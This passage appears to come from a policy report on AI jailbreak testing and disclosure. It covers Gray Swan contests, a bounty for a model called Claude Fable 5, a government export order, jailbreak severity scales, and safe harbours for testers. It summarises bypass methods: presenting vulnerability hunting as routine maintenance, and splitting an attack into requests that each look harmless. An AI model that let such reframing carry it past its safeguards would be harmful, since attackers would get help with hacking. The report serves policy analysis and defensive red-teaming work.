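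The results mostly support this answer. Google DeepMind sponsored the spring 2025 contest and the relaunch, yet between the two Gray Swan published results that ranked Google's model last. Eleven of the late 2025 study's authors worked for Meta, but Meta's model did worse than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven models that cheated least all came from those two companies, both Gray Swan clients. FAR.AI's test of July 2026 produced a similar pattern. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the two models whose safeguards held came from Anthropic and OpenAI, while the two that FAR.AI broke cheaply were Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI has also worked with Anthropic, so its test isn't a perfect check, but favouritism is unlikely to have produced the same pattern for two hosts with different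 methods.

So there is little sign that Gray Swan distorts its scores. A client has more room to influence what gets tested and what stays private, even when the judging is honest. It can help write the scenarios, keep an unreleased model out of the published comparison, or move a difficult test to a private arena.

Disclosure would be the easiest safeguard to add. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, reports each year how much of its revenue comes from AI developers and their employees. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees made up 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue, and donations from those of OpenAI employees made up 6%. Transluce also promises to label any evaluation that a developer paid for. These figures are hardly reassuring, but readers can take them into account. Gray Swan could publish the same information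 for each client.

Sponsors could also make nonrefundable payments into a common fund before a contest begins. A developer would then have less power to threaten the host over a bad result, although it could still refuse to sponsor the next round. Gray Swan could announce the list of models and the publication date together, and include any model that customers can already buy, whether or not its developer contributes.

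The UK institute and CAISI are well placed to check the scores because they have the full data from the late 2025 contest. They could regrade a random sample of attempts and publish how often they disagreed with Gray Swan's judges. Staff from both co-wrote the study, so people who had not worked on it should do the regrading. The developers would still not have to explain why an attack worked or what they did about it. Their customers could ask, and a buyer choosing between Gemini and Claude would have a reason to do so.

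## Claude Fable 5: a clean bounty result, an outside report and a government order

Gray Swan also helped run the bounty that Anthropic cited when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The bounty had found no universal jailbreak. Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on the model because of a report from outside the bounty, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all customers.

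Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners, mainly to defend important software. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Anthropic had added classifiers that detected requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report that accompanied the launch, reports that the model without safeguards wrote a working attack on part of the Firefox browser in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

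### What the 1,000 hours tested

At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic announced that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Those hours came from a public bounty on Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had fitted with similar safeguards. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported them as hours of attacks on Fable 5, as most readers would assume. Both models had the same classifier, but each had its own probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity and picks out conversations for the classifier to examine.

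Contestants had made about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, which Anthropic believed to be "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort". The average attempt therefore took

1,000 × 3,600 / 100,000 = 36 seconds.

The tasks included writing ransomware and breaking into a target system, so many of these attempts were probably quick tries that the safeguards stopped at once. In Anthropic's 2025 contest, each of the four successful entrants needed at least 33 hours. At 33 hours each, 1,000 hours would cover only about 30 people. Even at face value, by the 3/T rule, the clean result was consistent with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak about every 330 hours.

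A private bounty on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none successful, but it was short and its identity checks limited participation. Real attackers can automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface and return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, but Anthropic also acknowledged that contestants could do neither.

Anthropic's own automated attacker completed 5% of a set of mostly simple hacking tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. This is better evidence than the bounty that the new safeguards were an improvement, because the same attacker tried the same tasks on both models.

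Anthropic put the headline figure in the announcement but disclosed the bounty's main limits in a system card of more than 300 pages. The bounty's tasks also required attacks, whereas the report that later alarmed the government was mostly about finding weaknesses in code. A contestant who got the model only to find weaknesses would probably have earned nothing.

### A jailbreak that wasn't universal

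The UK AI Security Institute tested the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on topics such as finding and exploiting software weaknesses. After about two more days, they had extended the jailbreak to longer tasks involving tool use, in which the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps. They could not yet get the model to complete a long attack reliably, and were still working on this when Anthropic launched it.

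Whether this contradicts Anthropic's claim depends on what "universal" means. Anthropic's system card defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all hacking tasks at once, and the test tasks required the model to do the work, often over many steps. The institute's jailbreak worked across a range of subjects but failed on long tasks. At launch, Anthropic mentioned the institute's progress and limited its claim about outside testers to long tasks. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dropped that limit and stated that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for the model.

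Anthropic had used an easier standard in February 2025, when it recognised a jailbreak as universal for getting written answers to eight questions, without using tools. The institute's first jailbreak might have passed a test like that, although we don't know how many questions it could get answered. Anthropic has a reasonable argument for being stricter about hacking, because someone who receives written advice still has to carry out the attack. But a reader who knew only the word "universal" could not have guessed how far the institute had got in about two days.

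The institute called its findings interim and warned against using the time it took to reach them to compare Fable 5 with other models. Anthropic's card for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes safeguard tests by three other outside organisations but does not report how the institute's work on Fable 5 ended.

### From launch to withdrawal

A well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim of a bypass. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only public information. It added that talking a model out of a refusal does not switch off the separate classifiers.

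Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, got more attention. They had given Fable 5 some open-source code with known weaknesses. The model refused to look for security problems, but it found them when the researchers presented the work as ordinary maintenance. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House by phone. When Kahn wrote, it was unclear why Amazon had tested the model or when it had first told Anthropic.

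Officials then asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 with immediate effect, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

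The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

### Could weaker models do the same?

The administration called its source a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. The UK institute had judged that, without safeguards, the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had a way in. An official who heard of a bypass in the first week could not know how much of this ability the bypass had made available, and Anthropic could not take back any help the model gave in the meantime.

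Anthropic at first called the problem a potential narrow jailbreak and said it had received only verbal evidence. After reviewing Amazon's report, it ran the same material through other models. Those that found the same weaknesses included Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the weaknesses. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

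These results make it unlikely that Amazon's examples gave attackers anything new. They are weaker evidence about the technique itself, because the examples were easy. In another Anthropic test, on reproducing known weaknesses, the unprotected model succeeded 83.8% of the time and Opus 4.8 78.1%, so a handful of such weaknesses would rarely show a difference between the two. A harder test would use the technique on weaknesses that only the strongest model can find. If Fable 5 found those, the technique would be dangerous even if Amazon's examples were ordinary. Anthropic wrote that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it did not publish a test of this kind.

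### A reviewer whom the government distrusted

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the long-standing critic of bounties that buy silence, to review Amazon's report. In a blog post on 15 June, she agreed that the technique was simple and that it worked. But she called what it unlocked "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security". People who maintain software need a model to find a fault, repair it and write a test that proves the repair works. An attacker could use the first step, but she saw no way to block it without making the model worse for defenders. She called the export controls heavy-handed.

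The same day, she and dozens of other security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter, which soon had about 100 signatures, including some from staff at Google, Nvidia and Adobe. The signatories argued that other models could do the same reviews, and that the order took a good tool away from defenders while Chinese models were improving quickly.

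The signatories also wrote that models of the Mythos class were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks. Anthropic's own tests contradict this, at least for attacks, since the model without safeguards was ten times as successful as Opus 4.8 at attacking Firefox. The signatories had a stronger case when they questioned whether the reported bypass had made that ability available.

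An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's choice of reviewer had worsened the dispute and may have contributed to the export controls. According to Kahn, the source said the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". It also didn't help that Chris Krebs, whom President Trump had fired as head of the government's cybersecurity agency, vouched for her analysis.

Moussouris's politics have no bearing on whether Haiku 4.5 can find the same fault, which anyone with the code could check. There is more reason to question her independence, because Anthropic chose her and supplied the report, and she signed a letter taking the company's side on the day she published her review. But she also concluded that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed", which a company trying to get its model back would hardly have welcomed. Even a perfectly fair reviewer would have had trouble persuading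 officials who had no part in choosing her.

### The cost of the new classifier

Anthropic announced that it had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. This doesn't refute Moussouris's warning that any fix would make the model less useful for defence, because Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

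It did not say how much more often, but even a small increase affects many people. Suppose one programming request in 1,000 uses the technique, and the new classifier blocks 99% of those but also wrongly flags an extra 1% of honest requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 990 uses of the technique and an extra 9,990 honest requests, or about ten for each bypass it stops.

Blocked requests still went to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic had found could identify the same weaknesses. An attacker who wanted only what Amazon's researchers had obtained could therefore probably get it from Opus 4.8. The classifier made more sense as a precaution in case the technique also worked on harder problems.

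Researchers from CAISI, the UK institute's American counterpart, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI is not known to have published its tests. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why the government had to take the model away from all foreign nationals.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. None of these commitments requires Anthropic or the government to tell the public what the tests find.

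Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne where members of the public can report suspected jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. It also set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, but it still judges the reports itself.

### A scale for jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic and the government had no shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), has five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

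A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, and breadth is how many different hacking tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little work it takes to turn the method into an attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the method. The reviewer adds up the scores to find the level. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

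Adding the points works if each one multiplies the danger. If each point tripled the danger, a jailbreak with two points on one axis and one on another would be 3² × 3 = 27 times as dangerous as one with no points on either. But a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is harmless however many people use it. Adding points can't express that, so the scale needs its special rule for zero.

The reviewer can raise the level afterwards but never lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when there is no quick fix, when the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with other known problems, or when a single output is dangerous enough to justify it, such as one that reveals an unknown critical weakness in widely used software.

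Hayum had proposed four axes at CNAS on 26 June. Three closely resemble Anthropic's, and the other is depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a longer conversation or a long task with tools. He had no equivalent of Anthropic's ease of weaponization.

For example, suppose a tester gets a model to break into a small company's test network from start to finish, which no other public model can do. The method works on three of the ten networks tried and takes an expert two days of prompting each time. Only the tester and the developer know about it.

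| What it measures | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis | The imaginary report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks | High on both |
| Range of tasks | Breadth | Universality | Medium on both |
| Ease of turning the method into an attack | Ease of weaponization | None | Low, because an expert needs two days |
| Length of the work the model will do | None | Depth | Highest, because it completes a long task |
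| How many people could get the method | Discoverability | Diffusion | Lowest on both |

On Anthropic's scale, the low scores for ease and discoverability would probably keep this report's rating below critical, although a reviewer could raise it. Hayum gave no formula, so officials would have to weigh the great depth and danger against only one tester having the method. They might ask for a quick repair and leave the model available. His depth axis would also have made it easier to describe the UK institute's result in June, as a jailbreak that worked fully for single answers and partly for long tasks.

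Amazon's report would probably get a much lower rating on both scales. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report, the capability gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0, even though the technique was simple to use. On the CNAS axes, the report would score low for what the technique unlocked, but other axes would still measure how many kinds of request it worked on and how easily people could copy it.

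Anthropic's scale therefore gives great weight to the comparison with other models, and a jailbreak's score can change over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a well-known weakness in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to it in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the weakness. Making this comparison is sensible, but in June Anthropic decided which tools counted and ran the comparison itself, and it had the most to gain from a score of zero. The rule against lowering a score doesn't help if the first score is too low.

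Anthropic's draft does not name an outside scorer. Hayum wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and rate it. They would also decide what the public could safely learn. That would take the judging away from the developer, but whoever found the jailbreak would still need permission to publish.

### What has come of the channel and the scale

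Anthropic was using the scale by 1 September, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 said the company had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for that model, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. This is a weaker claim than "no universal jailbreak", the wording Anthropic used in June. The company's example of a critical jailbreak is one that is universal, easy to find and easy to use on a model that greatly helps attackers. A universal jailbreak known only to a few experts might not qualify. Anthropic did not say whether it knew of any jailbreaks at the high level, so the new wording leaves open the possibility that it knew of a universal jailbreak rated below critical, which the June wording had ruled out.

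The card describes some partial successes in useful detail. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. One was a repair that Anthropic's rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that looked harmless separately. Four of those ended in a working attack, but each time a weaker model from outside the test supplied the decisive steps. Anthropic expected that weaker models could have done as well unaided. Giving each of the 11 a level on Anthropic's scale would have shown readers how it applies the scale to real cases, but Anthropic did not do this.

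The same card describes a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search source code for weaknesses for any customer. The model still blocks searches of compiled programs, where the original code isn't readable, because attackers need such searches more often. In tests by Gray Swan, Fable 5.1 identified known weaknesses and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them, both of which Anthropic's rules permit. Less than three months after the export controls, Anthropic was openly offering much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a trick to get.

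This supports Moussouris's view that the behaviour was mainly useful for defence. It shows less clearly whether the government was wrong in June, because officials had less evidence then, and by September more models could find such weaknesses. Customers still benefited from the change, because Fable 5.1 interrupted defensive programming much less often than Fable 5 had at launch, though more often than Opus 5 did.

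Less information is available about the public reporting channel. Anthropic is not known to have published how many reports it has received through the HackerOne programme, how many it accepted or how quickly it responded. Outsiders could not tell whether a jailbreak reported in July led to a better classifier in August or only to a standard reply.

Work on a common scale has spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating for jailbreaks. The rating is modelled on CVSS, the usual scoring system for software weaknesses, and covers the capability gained, the scope and how easily someone could use the jailbreak. FAR.AI took a different approach in July, publishing its leaderboard with a minimum standard for the defences themselves,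 made up of measures that some developers already use. Unlike a severity rating, which is useful only after someone finds a jailbreak, such a standard can be checked beforehand.

### Accountability or unpredictable power?

The government did much of what Bovens expects from a forum. It questioned Anthropic, reached a judgement and imposed a consequence. Anthropic had to explain its safeguards and change them before it could sell the model again. No bounty or contest had put a developer under comparable pressure. The order also shows that a finding can have consequences even when the developer disputes it.

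But Anthropic had no rule for predicting the order, because the government had not announced how serious a jailbreak must be before it would restrict a model. The government also did not publish the evidence it acted on. In April the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, yet OpenAI's model stayed on the market. The difference may have been justified, because the model behind Fable 5 was much better at hacking. It averaged 10.75 on a test that awards up to 16 points for progress towards a full attack, while GPT-5.5 averaged 4.44. The government is not known to have given this or any other reason for treating the models differently.

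The Defense Department had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, asked whether security concerns or hostility to Anthropic had driven the later government order. He wanted Congress to write clear rules for testing and approving powerful models.

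The government's treatment of OpenAI is evidence that the security concern was genuine. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, reportedly because of similar worries about hacking. That request came before OpenAI's launch, whereas Anthropic received a binding order after it had launched. Both companies asked for a process they could rely on in future.

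On balance, the order made Anthropic answer for its safeguards, but it was a poor example of accountability. There was no standard that Anthropic could prepare for or that the public could use to judge whether the government had acted fairly. Access to the government was also unequal. Pliny posted a claim online and got a rebuttal through the press, while Amazon's chief executive could speak to the White House. Amazon's evidence may well have been better, but a student with equally good evidence would not have had that access. The bounty result did not protect Anthropic from the order, and perhaps it shouldn't have, since most of the testing was on another model.

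If CAISI had received Amazon's report on 10 June under a procedure both sides had accepted, it could have started with the comparison that Anthropic eventually ran itself, trying the same code on other public models. It could then have tried the technique on harder code. If the technique worked only on the easy examples, CAISI could have asked for a repair while customers kept using the model. If it worked on the harder ones too, the government would have had a much stronger case for a restriction, perhaps one limited to hacking requests. Nobody would have needed to argue about Moussouris's politics, because Anthropic would not have been choosing the reviewer.

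Such a judge might have made decisions Anthropic disliked. The UK institute was making progress on a jailbreak for long tasks when Anthropic launched Fable 5, and the judge could have told the company to wait for the result. A company that wants protection from arbitrary orders would have to accept decisions like that.

CAISI would be an awkward choice for the role unless its position changed. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order, and its parent agency did not publish the Arlington report. In early July, the Financial Times reported that the White House was speeding up work on a more systematic approval process, in which CAISI and the NSA would be crucial. Unless those agencies have to publish their ratings and reasons, outsiders will learn that a model has passed or failed without being able to question the decision.

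## Rules that would let outsiders test, report and publish without the developer's leave

Amazon's researchers and Pliny the Liberator tested Claude Fable 5 on their own initiative. Amazon was a business partner of Anthropic and had its own lawyers, but most people who test a model uninvited have no such protection. A developer that dislikes their findings can close their accounts or sue them.

### What a tester risks

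Anyone who opens an account with a chatbot accepts the developer's terms of service, which forbid requests for dangerous or abusive material. Testing whether the model will supply such material means asking for it, which breaks the terms. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found such prohibitions at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had reported that its image generator plagiarised pictures.

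A ban can also end a researcher's other projects if they depend on the same account. But it is unclear how common bans are, because Longpre and colleagues relied on informal conversations and kept most cases anonymous. They also did not hear from people whom the terms had deterred from doing their research.

American law adds further risks. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a company can sue someone who enters its computers without permission or goes beyond the permission given. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. Both laws also carry criminal penalties. Courts haven't settled how far either applies to someone who only types prompts into a chatbot, and a student can't easily afford the lawsuit that would decide the question. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI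 argued that the newspaper had used prompts to hack its model and gather evidence.

The US Department of Justice told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, it may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women, because that person isn't looking for a security hole.

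Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from Section 1201. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote in favour of protecting AI research, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The office rejected the request in October 2024, mainly because the obstacles the researchers described came from companies' control over their own platforms. That reasoning is fair, since a copyright exemption can't restore a researcher's closed account.

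### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for a legal and technical safe harbour, a commitment to protect people who test in good faith.

In the legal part, the developer promises not to sue testers who follow its published rules. It treats their work as authorised under the computer-misuse law, agrees not to bring claims under Section 1201 and waives any terms of service that forbid the research. In return, testers must stay within scope, leave other people's data alone, report what they find promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

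A criminal could claim to be a researcher, but the promise protects only people who can show afterwards that they kept to the rules, which somebody who sold a jailbreak to a gang could not do. This safeguard works only if the developer isn't the sole judge of good faith, and in 2024 both Meta and Anthropic reserved that judgement for themselves.

The technical part, a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts, is harder to keep. A developer's monitoring system can detect a request for a nerve agent, but not who is asking or why. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities and non-profit organisations vet researchers, give them traceable access and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already does something similar for researchers who study Meta's social media data. A developer unwilling to share control could instead let researchers appeal bans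 under published criteria, and reinstate those it had banned by mistake.

Vetting by institutions would help academics most. A self-taught jailbreaker with no university affiliation would still depend on the appeals process, and a developer could choose only partners unlikely to embarrass it, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. Their safe harbour also wouldn't protect researchers from criminal prosecution, because a company can't promise that a prosecutor won't bring charges. This matters especially for testing image generators, since producing some images is a crime whatever the reason.

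More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024. OpenAI extended its own safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. But in February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) gives one explanation, reporting that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government made them.

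Protecting testers from lawsuits doesn't ensure that anyone reads their reports, so *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, makes three proposals for handling findings. Testers would use a standard report form and follow common rules of conduct. Developers would open disclosure programmes that accept all kinds of flaws and offer a safe harbour. A shared system would send each report to everyone affected by the flaw, since the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models.

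### The terms on offer in 2026

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that covers part of this. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing of a model's behaviour, including attempts to get past its safeguards. They also promise to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorised work. According to HackerOne's guide to the terms, a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it can't withdraw the protection afterwards.

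HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour, which covers ordinary security research, in every new programme, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Opting in does not change a programme's scope, so a company can display the badge on a programme that accepts no reports about its models.

A developer's own rules can also contradict the badge. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure policy (2026), which closed to new reports that May, marks it as covered by the older safe harbour. Yet the policy protected only people whom Anthropic judged, "in our sole determination", to have acted in good faith. It excluded adversarial testing of Anthropic's models, although it gave an email address for jailbreaks. It also supported researchers' right to publish, but told them to wait for written notice from the company. A tester might win an argument about which statements counted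 with a lawyer's help, but would probably keep quiet without it.

Anthropic offers much better terms for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. Its reporting channel for these requires no NDA, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). People who use the channel are not paid, but they may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Testers in Anthropic's paid bounty for biological threats must stay silent even about jailbreaks it has fixed.

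Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the hacking channel after the government's export order. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the difference may also reflect the risk of more lasting harm from a leak in the biology bounty, since software companies can patch the faults a hacker would exploit.

Even the best of these terms leave the developer free to do nothing. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. xAI had not threatened to sue, so a safe harbour would have made no difference. Google directs people to report problems through buttons inside its products, and warns on its form for reporting illegal content that a submission doesn't guarantee any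 action.

### What 264 companies' policies say

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) collected the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no channel for reporting faults at 96 of them (36%). Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI faults in their policies.

Companies that did mention AI were most willing to hear about faults that resembled ordinary security holes. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, but only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and a complete fix may be impossible. The first reason fails when the user is dangerous, such as someone who wants help making a weapon.

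Safe-harbour clauses appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. There were 48 policies of the first kind and 120 of the second, so the total is about

0.67 × 48 + 0.18 × 120 ≈ 54.

That is about one in five of the 264 companies. Actual protection for people who test models is probably lower, because many of these clauses cover only faults that are in scope.

Policies that mentioned AI were also more likely to say how quickly the company would respond (65%, compared with 31% of other policies). A stated response time is the closest thing in the survey to a duty to answer, but a company that misses its own target usually faces no more than a complaint.

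A company's written policy does not always match what it does. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, did not mention AI faults in its policy but had fixed some that allowed what outsiders would recognise as attacks on its AI. Piao and colleagues also could not see private programmes. Their sample came from the market research firm Gartner's lists of AI products, so it provides little evidence about small companies that build on somebody else's model. Still, a tester has to decide whether to report a fault before knowing how the company will behave, with only the policy as a guide.

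### One report for several developers

A tester who finds a jailbreak that works on four companies' models has to find each company's reporting channel, learn its rules and fill in its form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and public databases of AI failures. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their forms ranged from seven to 53 fields.

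The count of nine includes Anthropic's and OpenAI's forms for reporting security faults, but both companies' bounties for biological jailbreaks forbid publication. This makes the count less encouraging than it looks, because customers have the least other evidence about the findings that are hardest to publish.

The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and then built a free tool, also called FLARE-AI. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because merely possessing the evidence can be a crime. For other flaws, it shows only the relevant questions. Reporters must answer six questions and can fill in up to 30 fields.

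The tester names the affected models, and the tool suggests where to send the report. Suggestions may include the developers, public registries and CERT/CC, which has coordinated software disclosure since 1988. The tester chooses the recipients, and the tool sends each one the same report in a machine-readable format. The tool keeps no copy by default, and testers who prefer to handle the report themselves can download it.

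This makes it harder for one company to bury a finding, because others have it too. But a working jailbreak becomes less safe with every person who receives it. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it before the developers repair their models, independently of the others. With 20 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18.

With only the four developers and CERT/CC, the figure is about 5%. A careful tester would therefore send the full method to those five and give the registries a short notice that leaves out the method.

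Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether their tool, FLARE-AI, leads to more reports or quicker repairs. During development, security researchers used it to report real flaws they had found earlier, which helped remove confusing questions but could not show how developers would respond. Recipients don't have to answer reports sent through it. The tool also can't release anyone from an NDA, so a tester who found a jailbreak in OpenAI's biology bounty could not safely use it to warn Google about the same jailbreak.

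### How open should a programme be?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the UK AI Security Institute published a blog post on programmes that invite people to get past AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advised developers to define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before opening the programme, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer.

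The agencies left several problems open. It is hard to judge how serious a bypass is without knowing where people will use the model. Developers also need a way to handle attacks that work on several models. Nor did the agencies know how public and open the programmes should be. They wrote that open programmes bring in more varied reports, while invitation-only ones make risks easier to manage. They suggested that a mixture might work best, in which anyone can take part but trusted testers get extra access.

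Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, replied for Intigriti, a company that runs bounties. He described two options between public and private programmes. One is visible only to people registered on a platform, perhaps after an identity check. The other shows everyone an outline and gives the details to applicants it accepts. He recommended that companies experiment, and pointed out that many researchers learn the skills that private programmes need in public ones.

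Both answers concern who may enter, but who may speak afterwards matters more for accountability, and a developer can decide that separately. It could admit 20 vetted biologists and let them announce how many jailbreaks they found, or open a contest to anyone and forbid all entrants to publish. A developer that limits entry for safety therefore still has to give a reason for limiting what testers may say.

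Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them on one scale, tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a deadline for repairs. It would then help the finder publish, and release figures on how often each model failed and how long repairs took. Until the clearinghouse exists, they want developers to publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company's leaders overruled the expert, the published statistics would show it.

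They want the developers to pay for the clearinghouse's bounties, which would create the conflict of interest that Gray Swan already has. Adam Gleave also runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers and might be a candidate for such work. A compulsory levy on every developer would be safer than voluntary contributions, because no company could threaten to withdraw its share after a bad result.

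### What the law can add

A levy and a duty to respond would both need a law. The closest existing rule is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories should give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. They must not retaliate with legal action or account closures when evaluators test the models or publish what they find. They also must not delay publication by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, unless publishing would seriously increase the danger.

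That goes well beyond the voluntary safe harbours, and the period is shorter than the 90 days Project Zero has traditionally given software companies. But the developer selects the evaluators, using criteria it publishes. Anyone it hasn't selected has no clear protection, and it seems a developer could meet the commitment with a few evaluators while keeping everyone in its bounty under an NDA.

The code is voluntary, but the Act applies to developers of the most capable models whether or not they sign. They must test their models against attack and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The code sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

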